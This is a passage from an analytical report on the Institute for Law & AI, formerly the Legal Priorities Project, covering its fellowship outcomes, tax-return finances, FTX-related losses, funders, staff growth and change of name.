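LawAI counted more than 200 participants at its three main events in 2025, about three times as many as the institute and the forum had in 2022. The Summer Institute on Law and AI replaced the Oxford week. It met for five days in Airlie, Virginia, and its speakers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. LPP had found the Hamburg conference too broad and recommended narrower events. The workshop on law-following AI and the four-day Cambridge Forum on Law and AI, which focused on EU law, were both much narrower. LawAI's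 2025 report mentions no writing competition.

LawAI offers much the same kind of evidence of its effect as LPP did. It reports a score of 9.6 out of 10 for willingness to recommend the EU track, but no score for the other two tracks. It also names more influential employers than LPP did. Two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more, along with one former summer fellow, had accepted jobs there for 2026. Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator that recommends LawAI to donors, also says that lawyers LawAI trained have reached positions where they can influence policy.

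Research scholars are LawAI staff, so only one of those five appointments can be credited directly to the fellowship. It may have contributed indirectly to others, because fellows sometimes become scholars. Alexandra Jumper did so after a US fellowship, but she had already worked as a lawyer at the State Department and clerked for two federal judges. The fellowship may well have turned her towards AI, but with that record she would have had a good chance of an influential legal job without it.

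## Money, staff and the change of name

A bigger fellowship programme needs more money and staff, and LawAI has had both since 2024. The American news organisation ProPublica collects the Form 990 tax returns that US non-profits must file each year. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which uses the legal name that LPP and LawAI share, has the figures for 2020 to 2024 and shows when the money came. For 2025, LawAI has published its expenses but not its income.

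| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $311,379 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $313,974 | $727,798 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | −$153,354 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $5,797,521 | $6,023,466 |
| 2025 | not published | $5.1 million | unknown | unknown |

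### Reading the accounts

US non-profits generally count an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the donor commits to it, even if the money arrives later and pays for several years of work. A group that spends $2 million a year and wins a $6 million grant for three years will show a surplus of $4 million in the first year and a deficit of $2 million in each of the next two, although its work hasn't changed. Expenses are therefore a better guide to an organisation's size than revenue, which depends heavily on when donors make their decisions.

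LPP's expenses fell only about 2% in 2023, then rose 84% in 2024. In 2025 LawAI spent about two and a half times as much as the year before. Revenue varied far more, falling by a third in 2023 and then rising eightfold. The fall looks milder over 2022 and 2023 combined, when LPP took in $2.42 million and spent $2.26 million.

In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project said it had spent about $1.1 million, which matches its tax return, and raised about $1.3 million, which is about $160,000 less than the revenue on the return. It did not explain how it calculated these figures. Timing is one possible reason for the difference, because a grant won in one year and booked in the next would fall into different years in the two counts.

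LPP wanted to raise at least $1.1 million in 2023, enough to keep going at the same size for another year. Its revenue was about 12% less than that, and $92,650 of it came from services rather than donations, the first such income LPP had reported. LPP had said in the annual report that it was considering paid research for other organisations, mainly those concerned with AI risk. LawAI now lists consulting as one of its three core activities, but services brought in only 2% of its revenue in 2024.

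The more worrying figure for 2023 is net assets (what an organisation owns minus what it owes). LPP's fell from more than seven months of spending at the end of 2022 to less than two and a half months a year later. The 2023 deficit accounts for under a third of the drop in net assets. The remaining $348,499 is not recorded in that year's revenue or expenses, and the figures on ProPublica come with no explanation.

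### What FTX's collapse cost

FTX is an obvious possible cause. The nearly $1.2 million from its Future Fund equals about four-fifths of LPP's 2022 revenue. The fund launched that February, and by June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023), an average of about $500,000 each. On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned and said it would probably be unable to honour its commitments.

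Nobody has published how much of the $1.2 million LPP actually had by then. The EA Forum entry that gives the figure uses the word "received", but its source is the Future Fund's list of grants, which doesn't show when the money was paid. It is also unclear whether LPP returned any money. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to try to reclaim some of the payments the company made before it failed, so even money LPP already had may have been at risk. LPP's public annual report doesn't mention any loss. It mentions the FTX crisis only to explain why longtermism had become harder to promote, and adds that some large effective altruist grantmakers had recently cut back.

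The missing $348,499 could be a promised grant that LPP wrote off, a repayment, or an accounting correction that had nothing to do with FTX. A write-off is slightly less likely given the date, because FTX failed seven weeks before the end of 2022 and LPP should normally have removed a worthless promise from its 2022 accounts, not its 2023 ones. A repayment agreed in 2023 would fit the date better, but this is guesswork. Whatever the cause, LPP met the shortfall from its reserves and kept its total spending almost level.

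### Who pays

LPP had depended on a small circle of funders from the start. Between late 2019 and the end of 2022 it applied for only 14 grants. It won ten in full and three in part, and one was still pending. This high success rate suggests that LPP asked funders who already shared its priorities.

In 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, directed $265,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to LPP. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, which compiles grants from funders' tax returns, lists another $135,000 that year from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, then the legal home of several effective altruism projects. This is probably the "over $130,000" that the forum entry credits to Effective Altruism Funds. If LPP recorded both sums in 2021, they made up more than half of its revenue that year.

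The traceable grants after FTX's collapse were much smaller than the Future Fund's. Tallinn gave $115,000 in a funding round for the second half of 2022 and $103,000 in one a year later. Open Philanthropy recommended $170,000 in general support for legal research on risks from AI and biosecurity. It also recommended $34,000 in February 2023 for research on litigation in South Asia, according to Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.) The litigation research was to cover animal rights and pandemic prevention as well as AI safety, so LPP could still attract money for subjects other than AI three months before it announced it would focus on AI.

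In 2024 the organisation received $7.7 million in contributions. Grantable traces $4,974,689 of this to the National Philanthropic Trust and $245,000 to Vanguard Charitable. Both run donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends which organisations should get it. The public tax return names the sponsoring charity but not the donor, so the $5 million may have come from one person or several dozen.

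Only two named funders appear for that year, both with small grants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave $15,000 for research on the design of global institutions. Good Ventures gave $75,000 for the Law & AI fellowship. Grantable dates this payment to 2024, so it may have supported the second year's fellows rather than the first year's. The four grants add up to $5.3 million, which leaves about $2.4 million in contributions with no identified source. Differences between the funders' financial years and LawAI's may explain some of that gap.

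Grantable also lists a payment of exactly $34,000 through the National Philanthropic Trust in 2023, the same amount as the litigation grant. If they are the same payment, the people behind Good Ventures had used the trust to fund LPP before. But this is very weak evidence about who gave the largest sum, the $5 million, because the trust handles money for a great many donors.

LPP wrote in 2023 that it wanted to avoid relying on "a handful of or even a single major donor". LawAI now describes its supporters as a "diverse group of organizations and individuals", without naming them. That may be true, but about 65% of its 2024 contributions seem to have come through one intermediary, and outsiders can't tell how many donors gave that money.

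At least one early backer, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists no grant to LPP or LawAI in its 2024, 2025 or 2026 rounds. In the same years it still supported other groups working on law and AI, including Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It also funded the ILINA Program, which grew out of Cecil Abungu's fellowship in Nairobi. LawAI may not have applied, as it had far more money by then.

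### From seven people to 28

In 2022 LPP had 6.1 full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure in which two half-time workers count as one. Management and operations took up 1.4 of these, and research and events the rest. By 1 January 2023 the total was 6.7. LPP's count included contractors who were closely involved in its work.

LawAI counts people instead, and reports that its core team grew from 20 to 28 during 2025. A headcount can be much higher than an FTE figure if many staff work part-time, but the difference here is probably small, because LawAI describes the increase as growth in "full-time core staff". Its 2025 report lists 31 people apart from the board and the outside research affiliates, or 28 without the two visiting fellows and one non-resident fellow. If the headcount and FTE figures are comparable, the staff roughly quadrupled in three years.

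Staff costs are harder to compare. They made up about 71% of LawAI's spending in 2025, or $3.6 million. The salary lines on LPP's 2022 tax return come to only 38% of its spending, which would be surprisingly low for a research group. LPP probably paid part of its international team as contractors, whose fees belong elsewhere on the form. The return's total for executive pay in 2022, for example, equals what Eric Martínez earned as treasurer and leaves out the $73,574 that Christoph Winter received as president. Winter had taken no pay in 2020 or 2021, and by 2024 he was earning $192,500.

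Both money and a shortage of candidates who already knew about longtermism limited LPP's growth in 2022. LPP had 79 applicants for its senior research posts and made one offer, which was accepted. About half of the applicants were professors of some rank, counting lecturers at British and Australian universities. Another 59 researchers filled in a general expression of interest, but LPP made them no offers. For 2023 it hoped to add one to three full-time equivalents but planned no formal hiring rounds.

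LawAI has since recruited in larger numbers. Eleven of its 28 staff are research scholars or senior research scholars, and at least two of those came through its fellowship. The narrower focus probably also helped, since a lawyer who wants to work on AI regulation does not need a view about the far future.

LawAI expected to grow by another 50% in 2026 and again in 2027, which would mean about 42 people at the end of 2026 and 63 at the end of 2027. Its plans for 2026 included new directors for talent, for programmes and for research on automating government work, along with more office space in Cambridge and separate legal entities in the UK and the EU. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* argues that LawAI could use considerable extra funding to meet demand for its work.

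In 2025 LawAI spent roughly $210,000 per member of staff, based on the average of its headcount at the start and end of the year. At the same rate, it would spend about $7.4 million in 2026 as it grew from 28 to 42 people, nearly as much as its revenue in 2024. Its reserves from 2024 cannot cover this for long, because it started 2025 with $6.0 million and spent $5.1 million that year. LawAI says it had substantial support from foundations and individuals in 2025, but unless that support was close to the 2024 level, the planned hiring would soon push its spending above its income.

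### One legal entity, two names

The name changed between the call for the summer 2023 fellowship, which LPP advertised under the old name, and the call for the 2024 one, which LawAI advertised under the new name. LawAI's 2025 report does not give a more precise date. Other websites adopted the new name later. The EA Forum entry still had the old title in April 2024, and a later version cites a LawAI publication from July of that year.

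The legal entity stayed the same. Legal Priorities Inc filed all five tax returns from 2020 to 2024, with Winter as president each time. The *Institute for Law & AI* donation page on the fundraising site Every.org has the same tax number as Legal Priorities Inc. On the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, the profile *Legal Priorities Inc* has the old legal name but LawAI's mission statement. In the 2025 report, Winter wrote that LawAI was entering its eighth year, which is correct only if LPP's first years are included.

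Even so, someone could easily think that LPP had closed. A search for the old name turns up a single annual report, a forum account with little recent activity, a major funder that went bankrupt and a year of falling income. A search of tax records for the new name may find nothing, because the returns are under Legal Priorities Inc. Some pages mix old and new information. Idealist's *Legal Priorities Project*, a listing on a site for non-profit jobs, still describes a group that works to protect future generations, but its link leads to LawAI's website.
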